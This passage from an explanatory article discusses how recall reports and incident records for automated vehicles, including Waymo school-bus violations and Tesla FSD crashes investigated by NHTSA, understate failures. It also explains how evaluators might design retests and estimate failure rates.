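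Repairs can also cover only part of the hazard. After Phoenix, the entry "misses ramp closure signs" would have been accurate, but a retest based on it wouldn't have included cones between two open-looking lanes. The broader entry "enters freeway lanes that are closed to traffic" would have led to tests with signs, cones, ramps and closures missing from the map. For school buses, evaluators should likewise count every time a car passes a stopped bus, whether the car moved off early or followed a wrong answer from a remote assistant.

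None of the three recall reports from 2026 contains test results for a remedy. A completed installation shows only that the cars have the new software. To show that a repair worked, the company would have to report how many times the condition occurred afterwards, on roads or in staged tests, and how often the car failed. NHTSA has started to develop performance standards for automated vehicles, according to its *Trump's Transportation Department to AV Developers*, but it has not said whether they will require such figures.

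### What incident reports leave out

A failure is usually recorded in these files because it caused a crash, a camera recorded the car breaking a law, or someone complained. If a car misses a lane closure at 3 a.m. and drives through without meeting anyone, there may be no report. NHTSA opened the school-bus investigation over a single incident and listed no earlier ones, but it inferred from Waymo's mileage that they were likely.

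Austin documented 19 school-bus violations and Atlanta six. The difference could come from the number of Waymo cars, the number of buses with cameras, or how thoroughly each district checked the video. Reports can also rise while the cars stay the same, because a district's staff probably look harder once they know about an investigation.

Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labeling had prevented a uniform search for crashes, and the agency believes this could have led to under-reporting. NHTSA learned of seven of the nine crashes from mandatory crash reports or the media, two from the manufacturer and none from complaints to its defects office. Near misses, in which the driver braked in time, are mostly absent from these records.

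The companies also write the recall reports, and the cause field is blank in all three from 2026. Drivers' statements can also be hard to verify. After a Tesla hit a police car at a closed emergency scene in Fairfield, California, on 13 October 2026, the driver reportedly told investigators that he had been asleep with FSD on. According to Digital Trends, nobody has independently confirmed that FSD was active at impact.

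Evaluators can still take test conditions from these reports, because one confirmed event shows that a failure is possible. Event counts can be misleading, because the events may not be independent. The seven Bay Area events happened on one day in cars of the same generation, so they may be closer to one failure repeated seven times than to seven separate failures. To estimate a failure rate, evaluators also need to know how often the cars handled the same conditions correctly.
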